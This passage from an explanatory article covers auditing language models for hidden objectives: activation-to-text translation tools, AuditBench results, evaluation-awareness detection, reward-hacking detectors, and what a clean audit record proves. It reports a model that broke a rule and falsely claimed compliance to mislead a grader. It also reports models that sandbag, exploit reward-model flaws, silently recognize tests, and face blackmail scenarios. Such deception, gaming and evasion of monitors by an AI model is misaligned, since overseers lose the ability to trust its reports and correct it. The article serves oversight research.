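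Most of the 14 cases also test whether an agent can say what a model does, but an auditor looking for misaligned reasoning has to find out why the model does it. In the flattery case, the agent can succeed by noticing that the model flatters people, without finding the reason. Some behaviours are also hard to detect without access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

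### Translating internal activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that may help auditors think of hypotheses. At each word, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, learns to describe $h$ in a short text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction accurate, which the researchers measure by the share of variance explained:

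$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average state. A score of 0 means the text is no more useful than knowing the average, and 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. The tools in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, changed their order and translated them into French. Accuracy fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

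The translations can reveal reasons that a model doesn't write down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Its written output contained no explanation, but the translations of its internal activity described the line as a way to mislead a grader.

The translations also suggest that models often recognize tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any translation referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. A summary on the website Noqta gives rates of about 16% for one test of destructive coding, 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

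These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often the model recognizes one. If each of a transcript's 50 translations had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be wrongly flagged. The method can also miss awareness. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the translations revealed this suspicion, probably because 50 points cover little of a long answer.

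Intervening on the model gives better evidence. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a translation so that it described even numbers as penalized instead of rewarded. They converted both versions back into internal activity and added the difference between them to the model's own activity. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The translation had evidently captured something that influenced the answer.

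They also tried the tool on the model that exploits reward-model flaws. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the hidden objective without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment* reports a success rate of 12% to 15% with the translations and under 3% without them. The agent that succeeded 13% of the time in 2025 was a different one, so the two results are not directly comparable.

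The gain is large in relative terms, but the test favoured the tool in two ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activity just before the midpoint of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know where to read. When the researchers read the activity two-thirds of the way through, the translations mentioned individual preferences but not their connection to reward models.

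The model's training data also included documents about its objective. A report counted as successful if it showed that the model had learned to identify its habits as documented flaws of reward models, and some translations named the Oxford study. Agents that could search only the early training data did even better than those that could search all of it, because they could find the invented study almost immediately with a query such as "reward model". An objective that emerged from training by itself might have no such documents for a model to recall or an agent to find.

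Translations often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model was reading, and found that general themes were more reliable than details and that claims repeated over several words were more likely to be true. They could not check claims about the model's beliefs in the same way. The tool also generates about 500 words or word fragments for each point it translates, which makes it impractical to cover every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 words or fragments.

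Tools that need less compute can detect one specific problem. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and built simple real-time detectors for it. These detectors suit a developer that already knows what to look for; otherwise, translations are more useful.

Lindsey says Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks, towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier. Lindsey also thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. On the evidence so far, text translations are too unreliable to be the main safeguard, because a tool that raises detection from under 3% to about 14% still misses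 most of what it is meant to find.

### What a clean detection record is worth

Future auditors may do much better. Suppose they examine 60 models with planted objectives and find every objective. If their true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest miss rate that would still produce it 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx0.049$$

The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 5% of such objectives. If they had missed one of the 60, the limit would be 7.7%.

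The calculation assumes 60 independent cases, but the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built contain only 14 different behaviours. If an auditor detected the behaviour in all 56, treating them as independent would put the upper limit on its miss rate at 5.2%. But if the four versions of each behaviour were always equally easy to detect, there would be only 14 independent cases, and the limit would be 19%. Auditing each model 16 times would measure how consistently the auditor finds these behaviours, but it would not lower the limit because it would not test any new ones.

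The limit also applies only to objectives like the planted ones. The best tool of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession, but when models were trained on demonstrations with the stronger protection, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. An auditor could test many models of the easier kind without a failure and learn almost nothing about how the same methods would do on the harder kind. Nobody knows which kind a naturally acquired aim would resemble.

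A record without misses doesn't show how often the auditor raises false alarms either. An auditor who claimed that every model had a hidden objective would miss none of the 60. To show that the record reflects skill, the auditor also needs to examine models without hidden objectives, not knowing which ones they are.

A developer mostly wants to know how much a clean audit should reassure it about its own model, which depends on how likely a hidden objective seemed before the audit. The table assumes that this prior probability was 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the auditor never reports a hidden objective in a model without one.

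| Chance of detecting a hidden objective | Probability of one after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 14%, roughly the rate with text translations | 8.7% |
| 35.5%, conversation alone in *AuditBench* | 6.7% |
| 58%, the best tool in *AuditBench* | 4.5% |
| 95%, the limit from 60 cases without a miss | 0.6% |

Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, as optimistic that such tools can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The first three rows support his view. The last row would reassure only a developer with good reason to think any hidden objective in its model would resemble the 60 the auditors found.
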